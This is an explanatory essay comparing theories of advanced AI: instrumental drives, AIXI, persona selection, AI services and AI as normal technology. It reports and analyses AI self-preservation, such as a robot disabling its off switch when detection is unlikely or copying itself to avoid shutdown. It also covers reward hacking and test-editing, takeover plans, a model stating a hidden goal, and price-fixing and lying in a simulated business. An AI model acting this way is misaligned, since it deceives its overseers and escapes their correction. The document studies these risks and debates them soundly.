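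| Drive | Why it leads to more or better chess |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A robot that is off plays no games |
| Keeping its goal | If the owner reprograms it to play draughts, it will play less chess |
| Acquiring resources | More chips let it look further ahead, and money pays for electricity |
| Efficiency | Any power it wastes could have gone into another game |
| Self-improvement | A better program plays better chess |
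| Creativity | A new method may beat all the ones it has |

Most of the right-hand column would still apply, with small changes, if the goal were poetry or profit instead of chess. In 2012 Bostrom generalised this into a thesis about intelligent agents. For the security advisor, it means that the country of geniuses would probably find chips, money and protection from its enemies useful, whatever its other goals.

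Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it, which is weaker than a prediction of what the robot will do. Suppose the owner has a 10% chance of catching the robot tampering with the switch, and would scrap it immediately. Tampering is now worth only 0.9 × 9,990 = 8,991 games, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Once it hides well enough that the chance of being caught falls below about 4.9%, it tampers. Its goal hasn't changed, so the owner can't conclude much from its earlier good behaviour.

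Some goals would not produce all of these drives. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and another whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible. A robot whose only goal is to finish its current game would benefit much less from a new data centre.

The calculation also assumed that the robot was already an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro argued in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) that a powerful AI would turn itself into something close to one. Any irrational habit would make it less effective at achieving its goals, so a system that can redesign itself has a reason to remove the habit. Yudkowsky adds that developers might end up with goal-directed systems without intending to. The world is so complicated that a fixed book of rules would need an enormous number of entries to work well, while a system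 that looks for actions that achieve a goal can be much simpler.

Both arguments are plausible but incomplete. Omohundro's argument works only if the AI can find its own irrational habits, knows how to remove them and doesn't value them for their own sake. People disagree about whether theorems on coherent choice complete his argument.

### The danger in the plans

Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from facts about the world, namely which plans would work. He thinks many people look for it in the wrong place, such as an AI's character or its desire for power. A plan that gets rid of the people who might interfere would produce more paperclips, whether a mind, a time machine or a random process comes up with it.

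In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would succeed at something far beyond current human ability, such as inventing fast whole brain emulation. Shorter plans are more likely to be picked. Bensinger thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. Such a plan needs a lot of knowledge and technology, which could also do many other dangerous things. It is also more likely to succeed if it includes collecting resources and removing threats, and humans could be both a resource and a threat.

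Some invented numbers show how this could happen without any malice. Suppose 1 plan in 100 includes taking over most of the world's computers. Those plans reach the goal 1 time in 1,000, and all the others 1 time in 10 million. Out of a billion plans:

- 10 million include the takeover, and 10,000 of them work.
- 990 million don't include it, and 99 of them work.

If 1% of the possible plans for a hard goal include a takeover, selecting only for plans that work can raise that share to about 99%. If the goal is to make a cup of tea, plans with and without a takeover might work equally often, and the share would stay at 1%. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* quotes a colleague of its author who locates the problem in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than in the AI.

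But the result depends heavily on where the plans come from. Suppose a system that learned from human writing suggests a takeover in only 1 plan in a million. Out of a billion plans, 1,000 would then involve a takeover. One of those would work, compared with about 100 of the others, so the share of successful plans that involve a takeover falls from 99% to 1%. A harder goal can raise that share again, because if no ordinary human plan would achieve the goal, only takeover plans can succeed.

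Bensinger expects today's methods to produce AI whose plans are closer to randomly chosen ones than to those of a civilisation of John von Neumanns. He compares a system that predicts human writing to a weather model, which can predict clouds without being a cloud. Amodei disputed this sort of reasoning in 2026. The thought experiment can't settle the dispute, because it assumes that the plan is random.

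In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether developers could keep the good plans and leave out the dangerous parts. Ngo described an AI that only writes plans for imaginary situations and does not itself try to bring anything about. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anyone could give it the real situation and carry out its answer. Ngo then asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is still lethal.

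Ngo's better point was that AI would probably become far better than people at understanding the world, and at some research, before it became good at seeking power. People could then use it to work on safety. Yudkowsky thought the skills overlapped too much for this. He compared such an AI to a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Someone could perhaps build one on purpose, but you wouldn't expect to get one by training a good driver.

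### Search without limits

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is what this kind of search becomes with unlimited computation. Its possible worlds are all the computer programs that could be producing its observations. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the weight 2 to the power −ℓ(q), so a 10-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. After discarding the programs that don't fit what it has seen so far, AIXI gives each action a the value

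V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a),

where R(q, a) is the total reward it would get in world q if it took action a and then carried on choosing by the same rule. It takes the action with the highest value. AIXI takes no interest in what its programmers meant the reward to encourage. As Wikipedia notes, some people find this paradoxical in something so intelligent.

No machine can run AIXI. To check whether a program fits its observations, AIXI has to run the program and compare the output. Some programs take a very long time to produce their next output, and others run forever without producing it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop, so AIXI can't always determine whether to keep waiting. A time limit on each program solves this problem but still leaves an enormous amount of computation. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to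 100 bits, and 100 bits is enough for only a dozen characters of text.

AIXI is also an awkward model for studying self-preservation. It considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so none of those worlds contains an exact copy of AIXI that someone could unplug. Omohundro's chess robot is a better example because it can represent its own off switch.

### What would count against the model

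Supporters of the ideal-agent model don't claim it describes every AI. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that "sufficiently strong" optimisation may produce agent-like processes inside an AI, and lists abilities that would make a system advanced enough to worry about, such as mastery of biology or molecular nanotechnology. When Ngo asked why training should produce such agents, Yudkowsky replied that it depends on how hard you optimise, and that training produces plenty of AIs that are nothing like superintelligences. On this view, an AI that orders eggs for a kitchen with no stove is just a weak optimiser.

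That restriction is fair, but it could make the model unfalsifiable. If the only sign of strong enough optimisation is that an AI makes no obvious mistakes, then any obvious mistake shows that the optimisation was too weak.

In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally beats the best professionals. He slowly surrounded its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, and it didn't respond until too late. Another program had found this weakness by playing more than a million games against KataGo. Until then, most people would have called KataGo instrumentally efficient relative to any amateur. A supporter of the rational-agent model can reply that Pelrine needed a computer's help to learn the trick, or that KataGo needed more training. But the case shows that a system can be far better than people on average and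 still have a weakness that an informed amateur can exploit repeatedly.

Ngo argued that a deep theory of intelligent behaviour should already have made some surprising predictions that turned out to be right, as probability theory has. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions look unimpressive only because everyone already knows them. His examples were that people want some things more than others, think some outcomes more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose, and that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they look for another. Ngo answered that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already had, and that making predictions in advance is the best protection against this.

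Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than physics allows. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he could end the debate by telling people that they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine. He compared his position to being lost in a forest, where you make your best guess at which way is north and start walking, but shouldn't be as confident as someone with a map. There were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, but he thought that refusing to guess would mean relying on some other theory without admitting it.

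Yudkowsky's supporters also have an answer to people who want a detailed story of how AI would defeat humanity. MIRI quotes Jack Rabuck, who listened to a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky and concluded that he was predicting an outcome that many paths lead to, rather than a particular path. This is the chess argument again, but the evidence is weaker because Stockfish has thousands of wins on record, while nobody has yet seen a superintelligence compete with humanity.

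Still, Yudkowsky made at least one prediction that doesn't depend on how many mistakes an AI makes. He told Ngo in 2021 that he could believe an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before AI became a threat to the world. He was much less willing to believe this of an AI designing microscopic machines that factories built from proteins could make, because he thought that would take a dangerously general kind of planning. A narrow, harmless AI that managed it would be good evidence against his view, but running the test could be fatal if he is right.

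## The case that AI will be neither

Some people expect advanced AI to resemble neither a fast human nor an ideal agent, though they disagree about what it will be like. Amodei expects something with a personality that training shapes and can distort. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects a large collection of separate services. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a powerful technology that people and organisations keep under control, as they do with electricity.

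### Characters learned from human writing

Amodei popularised the idea of AI as a "country of geniuses", but he rejects the argument that such a country would inevitably seize power. As he describes it, the argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with nearly any task. An AI trained on a wide range of tasks would therefore learn either to want power or to reason its way towards power whenever it gets a task, and it would keep doing so after training.

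Amodei thinks people who say this mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. They assume that an AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says Anthropic's researchers have found that AI models are much more complicated than that. In pretraining, a language model picks up a vast range of human-like motivations, or personas, which are stable characters it can take on. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas, and less to give the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

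*The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), sets out this theory in more detail. To continue a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a web forum, a model needs some representation of what the speaker believes and wants. Developers make a chatbot by giving the model a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and training it to write the Assistant's lines well. On this theory, the Assistant is rather like a character in a novel, and you can predict what the chatbot will do by asking what that character would do.

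Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put security holes in code when users made ordinary requests. The model then started expressing desires to harm people or take over the world, which have no obvious connection with programming. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would sabotage code without being told to.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the model gives a 99% probability to the Assistant being a conscientious programmer and 1% to its being a malicious one. A conscientious programmer leaves a security hole like this 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one 20% of the time. After one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is

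(0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 67%.

If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would have supplied it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. Researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code with requests for it added, and the model did not become broadly hostile. Marks and colleagues doubt that training is quite as simple as updating probabilities, but it is hard to see why the request would matter so much if training only taught the model to produce certain code.

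Amodei describes a similar case from an experiment in Anthropic's real training environments. The company told its model Claude not to cheat, but some environments made cheating possible, and Claude cheated. It then began to misbehave in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic fixed this by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the company understand its environments.

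Researchers have also looked for personas inside the models. In GPT-4o, one group found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when training on bad examples made the model hostile. The pattern also appeared when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters. The model behaved worse when the researchers strengthened the pattern and better when they weakened it. Anthropic found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as happiness and fear and affect its behaviour, though this doesn't show whether Claude feels anything. Marks and colleagues admit that the evidence may be lopsided, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

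Amodei also mentions research on introspection. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) reports that Claude models can answer questions about their own internal states with surprising accuracy. This supports his argument less strongly, because an AI with only one goal might also be able to describe its internal states.

A bigger problem is that human writing contains almost every kind of character, so the theory can explain almost any behaviour. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it took this from stories about AI, which seems right, since it is hard to imagine what training would have rewarded such an answer. But an AI that imitates a paperclip maximiser well enough could be as dangerous as a real one. In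 another test, Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise profit in a simulated business, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. It might have been playing a ruthless businessman or choosing whatever made the most money. Researchers could try to distinguish the two by testing whether it would take profitable actions that even a ruthless businessman would refuse.

One experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect what a model writes outside the Assistant's own turns. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose its next task. Heads means a probability puzzle, which Claude likes, and tails means planning how to poison a city's water supply, which it dislikes. The message stops just before the result. Claude filled in "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its later training, the model typically gave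 the two results about equal probability across 50 versions of the test. The user was still speaking, so a model that only kept the Assistant in character had no obvious reason to favour heads.

Marks and colleagues would count behaviour very unlike that of any real or fictional character as evidence against their theory. They make an exception for some strange mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, because an AI, like an author, can write a character badly. They expect the theory to become less reliable if developers do far more training after pretraining, or train AI for jobs with little human precedent, such as directly running machinery in hundreds of factories. Developers did much more of this training after pretraining in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not notice the theory becoming less reliable.

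Amodei is still not confident that AI will be safe. An AI might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. It might seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, rather than because it has worked out that power would help it do something else. He thinks that some strange behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that people can recognise this risk without knowing in advance which ones.

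### Goals and habits

Yudkowsky responds to this kind of objection by arguing that even a paperclip maximiser isn't "monomaniacally focused" in the sense critics attack. He and others talk about an AI that wants one thing because it makes the explanation simpler, and he thinks an AI that wants a hundred things would behave in much the same way.

Suppose an AI has a tonne of steel, and values each paperclip at 2 and each staple at 3. Each takes one gram of steel. Making only staples gives it a total value of 3 million, and every paperclip it makes instead lowers that total by 1, so it acts as though staples were its only goal. If it stops caring about staples after the first 1,000, it makes 1,000 staples and turns the other 999,000 grams into paperclips. With a hundred goals, it puts nearly all the steel into whichever one is slowest to run out of value.

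This is a good answer to the complaint about a single goal, though it matters what the goals are. If the AI also cared enormously about leaving people their steel, it might make very little of anything. The second part of Amodei's complaint is that an AI may not choose its actions by comparing their results at all.

Suppose a company asks an AI to write payroll software by Friday. If the AI writes and tests the code, it has a 95% chance of success. If it first copies itself to outside servers in case someone shuts it down, the chance rises to 96%. An AI that chooses whichever action maximises the chance of the software being written would make the copies, while an AI with trained habits of writing code would start coding. The second AI might understand the argument for making copies and still not act on it, just as a person can find no flaw in an argument for taking over the world and still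 not try to do it.

Training can produce bad habits. If an AI gets high scores in training by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass, it will probably learn to edit tests. Developers can look for that habit and train against it, whereas an AI that reasons from the goal of getting a high score could keep finding new ways to cheat.

People sometimes work backwards from a goal, as they had to do to put humans on the Moon, and sometimes rely on intuition. In most established fields, experts see the right move immediately, and trying to reason everything out is the mark of a novice. Yudkowsky's side replies that to see how powerful reasoning from goals is, we should look at cut-throat competition, where people can succeed or fail by huge margins, rather than at ordinary human work.

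The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that intelligent systems are more like bundles of habits. Evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they came to care about play and friendship for their own sake, and how much they care about each depends on the situation. The author asked a critic whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximiser with one simple goal. Presumably most people would refuse, and an AI with many values would have the same reason to refuse.

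Another critic pointed out that nobody has to take the pill, because people or AIs with messy values can build a separate machine that maximises. For example, they could repeatedly ask an existing AI for a hundred plans, have it estimate how likely each is to achieve the goal, and carry out the best one. The critic admitted that this loop is inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals, but expected it to get more efficient if people were determined enough. It can only choose from the plans the AI proposes, so at first it might pick fairly ordinary human ones.

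Some critics of Amodei go further and argue that an AI that doesn't seek power in some form won't be capable enough to do what people want. They add that even if a developer built a capable AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did, probably with less effort. The first claim looks false for payroll software, and probably for a lot of other work. Amodei's defenders say the second is about reckless developers, which isn't the argument he was answering. They are right, but the security advisor still has to worry about reckless developers.

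Judging by chess, the maximising AI could be much stronger, though its advantage may be smaller where the results of an action are hard to predict. Stockfish combines a trained judgement of positions with a search through possible moves, and it plays much worse without the search. A chess program can check millions of positions quickly and exactly, but a company that wants to know how its customers will react to a new price has to guess or try it.

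One of these critics says it doesn't matter whether any particular future AI reasons from goals, so it is hard to know what evidence would change their mind. A fair test would give the same chips to AIs that act on trained habits and AIs that maximise, and have them run competing companies for years. If the AIs with trained habits kept winning as the work became longer and less familiar, that would be good evidence that maximising isn't always stronger. If adding a planning loop reliably made an AI win, and the AI also started collecting money and permissions it had no immediate use for, Amodei should worry more about the simple story he rejects.

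### Services without a single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks people went wrong earlier, when they assumed that advanced AI would be one agent. He complains that studies usually cast AI as the mind of a rational agent. He prefers to start with how people develop AI systems, which tasks the systems perform, and what people could then automate. Rohin Shah, in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, summarises Drexler's core idea as looking at the path by which developers will reach general intelligence.

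Suppose a property company wants to put up a block of flats. One AI service draws plans, another checks that the building would stand up, and another estimates the costs. The company picks a plan, then pays for a service that schedules the building work. Each service has a limited task and budget, and stops when it has finished the task. The structural service might search extremely hard for the cheapest safe beam, so the ideal-agent model could describe it well within that task, but no service has the goal of getting the flats built by any means necessary.

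Drexler applies the same idea to AI research. Different services would design, train and test new systems, including better services for doing research. Progress could become very fast without any single AI rewriting itself. People could still build agents, but they wouldn't need to. Drexler calls agents "a class of service-providing products", in a line quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*.

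The report came out a month before OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Four years later, Drexler wrote that language models were very different from anything he had expected, but that his general picture fitted them quite well. That picture still fits in that a developer can use the same model for millions of short, unrelated jobs, but it fits less well when customers ask for an AI that will work towards a goal for months.

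Services may be enough for someone who wants flats, but someone who just wants more money would prefer an AI that they could tell to earn it with almost no supervision. Andon Labs asked roughly this of Luna, the AI that runs its shop. Also, a service that makes plans, a service that carries them out and a program that passes messages between them can together form an agent, even if nobody designed any of them as one.

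Drexler's arrangement is safest if the services can catch each other's mistakes. Amodei points out that AI companies use broadly similar training methods, and that all their systems might come from a very small number of base models. If the service that designs the beam and the service that checks it come from the same model, they may make the same mistake. The property company would do better to buy them from different developers, if those developers' base models and training methods differ.

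Drexler should change his mind if unsupervised agents become much better than collections of services at the same work, especially AI research. People who expect a single agent to take the lead should change theirs if AI automates nearly all of that research and still no system is in charge of it.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. Normal technologies can still be enormously important, since they include electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reject what they see as a common habit of treating AI like a separate species. They also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and don't think that extreme intelligence would give AI control of the world in any case.

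Narayanan and Kapoor don't find it useful to think of AI as a human-like intelligence either, at least for predicting its effects on society. They say that whether one person should think of a particular AI as an intern or a tutor is a separate question, so their view need not contradict Marks and colleagues, who recommend thinking about chatbots in human terms. You could use the persona theory to predict how a chatbot will respond to an insult and still think the theory is of little use for predicting unemployment.

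Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a passage that divides intelligence into capability and power. Capability is being good at tasks, and power is being able to change the world around you. A brilliant structural engineer with no money, licence or staff has the capability to design a bridge but not the power to build it. On this view, people today have far more power than their distant ancestors because they inherited better tools and more knowledge, and biology explains little of the difference. AI is another tool that adds to its users' power.

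Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. They think that AI will transform the economy over decades, because after a method is invented, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to decide to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of electrification, which took 40 years to make factories more productive because their owners had to redesign them. Narayanan applies the same reasoning to AI in a set of slides, noting that when about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

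One reply is that AI can use tools and institutions too. Amodei notes that an AI without a body could take over existing robots, or pay or persuade people to do things for it. The engineer can't build a bridge alone, but she can if someone gives her a construction company. Andon Labs gave Luna a small amount of power in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor mean. The two can answer that the owners chose to do this and could have kept more control. That is reassuring if most owners would keep more control even when their competitors don't.

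In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "normal" did not mean that adapting to AI would be trivial. They say they would ideally have called the original essay "AI as Technology", but that title wouldn't have made clear what they were arguing against.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position and announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They accept that AI might automate AI research, and want to test how close it is to doing so. The 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policies. The new article does call for "dramatic institutional change", though mostly to help society cope with AI and benefit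 from it.

Their main example is medicine. Some people think superintelligence will quickly cure nearly every disease, and others reply that clinical trials take years whatever AI discovers. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask how to speed them up, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. They accuse many AI chief executives of ignoring such obstacles, and link to Amodei's prediction of a century of progress in a few years. This is a bit unfair to Amodei, whose estimate already allows for clinical trials. He and Kapoor's group actually disagree about how quickly AI could get round the obstacles.

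Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) with people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. Both sides agreed that developers haven't solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people want. They also agreed that nobody should let AI run critical systems on its own, or let it improve itself without monitoring.

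Narayanan and Kapoor made some predictions that would count against their view if they failed. One is that AI on its own won't do much better at forecasting or persuasion than people using AI. If it did, keeping a person involved would start to look like a handicap, and companies would have a strong reason to stop doing so. Their opponents should reconsider if people still make the important decisions many years after AI becomes better than experts at nearly every task that researchers can test.

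AI research could provide the earliest evidence of which side is right. According to Kapoor and colleagues, AI has improved very quickly at work that a computer can check but much less at open-ended work, and the gap is growing. They gave AI agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. They plan to keep repeating the test with newer models. If reviewers start accepting the papers, Kapoor and colleagues will have to give up much of their doubt about AI automating its own development, but they could still expect hospitals and factories to change slowly.

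## What the step from chimpanzees to humans shows

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago. Humans have since built cities and rockets, and chimpanzees live in forests that humans could cut down. People who forecast AI use this history in two ways.

The step from chimpanzees to humans is used in two arguments about AI. In the first, it serves as a ratio: AI will be to people what people are to chimpanzees, so we will be no match for it and won't understand what it is doing. Vinge's example of a dog that never has a human insight, however fast it thinks, is part of this argument. In the second, the step serves as a threshold. A fairly small change in brains made humans enormously more powerful, so a fairly small change in AI might do the same for AI.

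The ratio is about how far AI will get, and the threshold is about how suddenly. AI could take fifty years to get as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees, or it could jump ahead in a month and stop at the level of a very good research institute.

### Bigger brains

Human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but they have the same main parts. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex in humans. Humans have no extra module for engineering that would explain why they reached the Moon.

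Much of the brain's growth is recent. In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) put it at 56 billion extra neurons in about two million years. But technology sometimes improved without a bigger brain. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, our distant relatives the australopiths began making stone tools more than 2.8 million years ago, and their brains didn't grow noticeably as a result, even though this toolmaking is beyond anything today's apes do. One skull from around the time of the early cut-marked bones held 450 millilitres, compared with an average of 446 for an earlier relative.

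If a bigger brain simply made humans better at thinking in general, young children should beat apes at all kinds of tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. Children and apes did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Some tasks were about objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward after it was moved. Others were about people, such as watching someone solve a puzzle and then solving it too.

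| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where the reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution someone has just shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
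| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better at using the stick. On the social tasks the children did twice as well, and the gap was widest in copying. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from each other, which children use to learn everything else.

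The tie is less impressive than it looks, partly because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a human of that age would easily have beaten them at most of the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues would attribute that to what children learn from other people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of this learning from that of a large brain growing up. Lucky guesses were also possible on most of these tasks, which brings everyone's scores closer together. The children did better at three of the four tasks about causes, so Herrmann and colleagues allow that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

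A later experiment raises a more serious doubt. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons. The monkeys did about as well as apes, even though a chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus macaque. If the tasks barely detect a fourfold difference between monkeys and apes, they could easily miss the effect of a similar difference between apes and humans. The children's lead in copying is much harder to dismiss.

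### Knowledge that accumulates

In the Inquirer's *Our collective brain* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich asks readers to imagine that they and their colleagues are competing against a troop of capuchin monkeys to survive for a year in a remote African forest. The humans have no clothes, knives or matches, and the team with more survivors wins. Henrich bets on the monkeys. Office workers don't know which plants are poisonous or how to make a fishing net, and few would work it out before they starved. Hunter-gatherers know these things because they learned them from people who had learned them from others.

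Cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits and improves, can also be lost. About 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia. The Tasmanians then lost, or never developed, bone tools, fitted winter clothing, boomerangs and durable boats, while technology on the mainland kept improving. Henrich attributes this to the island's small population, because a skill that only a few experts have can die out by bad luck. A single island can't rule out other causes, but it seems unlikely that the Tasmanians' brains got worse.

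Small improvements in copying can matter a great deal. Call the probability that a pupil copies a skill correctly p. The inventor has the skill, the first pupil has it with probability p, the next with probability p², and so on. The expected number of people in the chain who have it is

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

If p is 90%, the skill lasts for 10 people on average. At 95% it lasts for 20 (Ngo, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*), and at 99% for 100.

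Complicated skills need even more accurate copying. Making a bow might involve ten techniques, from choosing the wood to twisting the string, and the bow is useless if the pupil gets one wrong. If a pupil has a 90% chance of copying each technique correctly, they get all ten right only 35% of the time, and the chain lasts for about 1.5 people. At 95% it lasts for 2.5, and at 99% for about 10. A group of fairly good copyists could therefore keep simple skills for generations but lose bow-making almost as soon as someone invented it.

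One of Ngo's readers objected that this implies a jump for each skill, but not necessarily in the number of skills a group has. People can learn to catch a fish long before they can learn to build a house, so skills might arrive one at a time as copying improves. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that accurate copying probably matters more when some skills depend on others.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a group's stock of skills. The group starts with two of ten possible simple skills. At each step it invents another of the ten from scratch, combines two skills it already has, modifies one, or loses one. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with many different probabilities for these four events.

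The probability of losing a skill, which stands in for bad copying, mattered most, accounting on its own for 75% of the variation in how rich the culture became. Combining skills accounted for 30%, and inventing them from scratch made no significant difference. Culture never built up when more than half of the steps were losses. It built up a little when exactly half were losses, and much more when 40% were.

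Part of the jump is simple arithmetic. If a fraction r of the steps are losses, the group gains at most

(1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r

skills per step on average. Over 5,000 steps, that comes to nothing when r is 0.5 and up to 1,000 skills when r is 0.4. Any model that adds and subtracts skills in this way will have a threshold at one half. Loss still mattered most when Lewis and Laland let the four rates vary independently, so the main result is sound. But they say that nobody has measured how accurately different species copy, which means the model can show how humans might have crossed a threshold without showing that they did.

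Culture and larger brains both contributed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, and *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how each could have driven the other. A larger brain needs more energy and makes birth harder, so it is an advantage only if there is enough useful knowledge to put in it. Once a group has a lot of knowledge, children with room for more of it do better. Their descendants add to the knowledge, and a still larger brain becomes worth having. In the model, this runaway growth happens only under narrow conditions, including very accurate copying.

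AI has an obvious advantage here because software can copy a skill perfectly, so in the formula p is 1 and the chain never ends. It is less clear how much this adds for a civilisation that already has books, schools and the internet. The larger gain may have come from going from passing on almost no skills to passing on most of them, which would leave a smaller gain for AI.

### A little more uranium

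Yudkowsky and Soares compare the human story with nuclear fission. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and on average k of them go on to split another atom. Start with 1,000 neutrons and let this happen 1,000 times. If k is 0.99, the reaction has died out:

1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04 neutrons.

If k is 1.01, it has run away:

1,000 × 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000,000 neutrons.

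Adding a little uranium moves k smoothly from the first value to the second without changing the individual neutrons. This is a threshold effect, in which a small change in an underlying quantity causes a large change in results. Yudkowsky and Soares think something like it happened to our ancestors, whose brains got slightly bigger and better at each step until they could do things no other animal could.

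They don't claim to know what the crucial quantity was. It might have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture in which every part had to be good enough before any of it helped. So they don't think anyone can look at a current AI and tell how close it is to a threshold. Crossing one might take a model three or four times larger, or a new design and ten years of research.

Size alone probably isn't enough to produce a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. This more than thousandfold increase took four years and equals five or six steps as large as the one from chimpanzee brains to human brains. AI became much more useful, but none of those steps had anything like the effect of the human one. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that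 the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also took about a fourfold increase in neurons, but had little effect.

Yudkowsky can accept all this, because he expects most increases to be unremarkable and one of them to change everything. His view fits the evidence so far, but it would fit almost any evidence from before that one increase, so it is little help in predicting when the increase will come.

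Alexander also converts the human step to AI's timescale. The step took seven million years, about 1.4% of the 500 million since complex animals became common. AI research began in the mid-1950s, and 1.4% of its history is about one year. Alexander rightly calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason for research to keep pace with evolution. But it explains why people who take the human case as their guide worry about having so little warning.

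### What evolution selected for

The best-known reply to the threshold argument comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for having surviving offspring in a forest, not for being good at technology. An individual chimpanzee gets little benefit from passing knowledge on to the next generation, and evolution doesn't select for a change because it might help distant descendants. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful AI, so they will constantly look for such changes and adopt them one by one.

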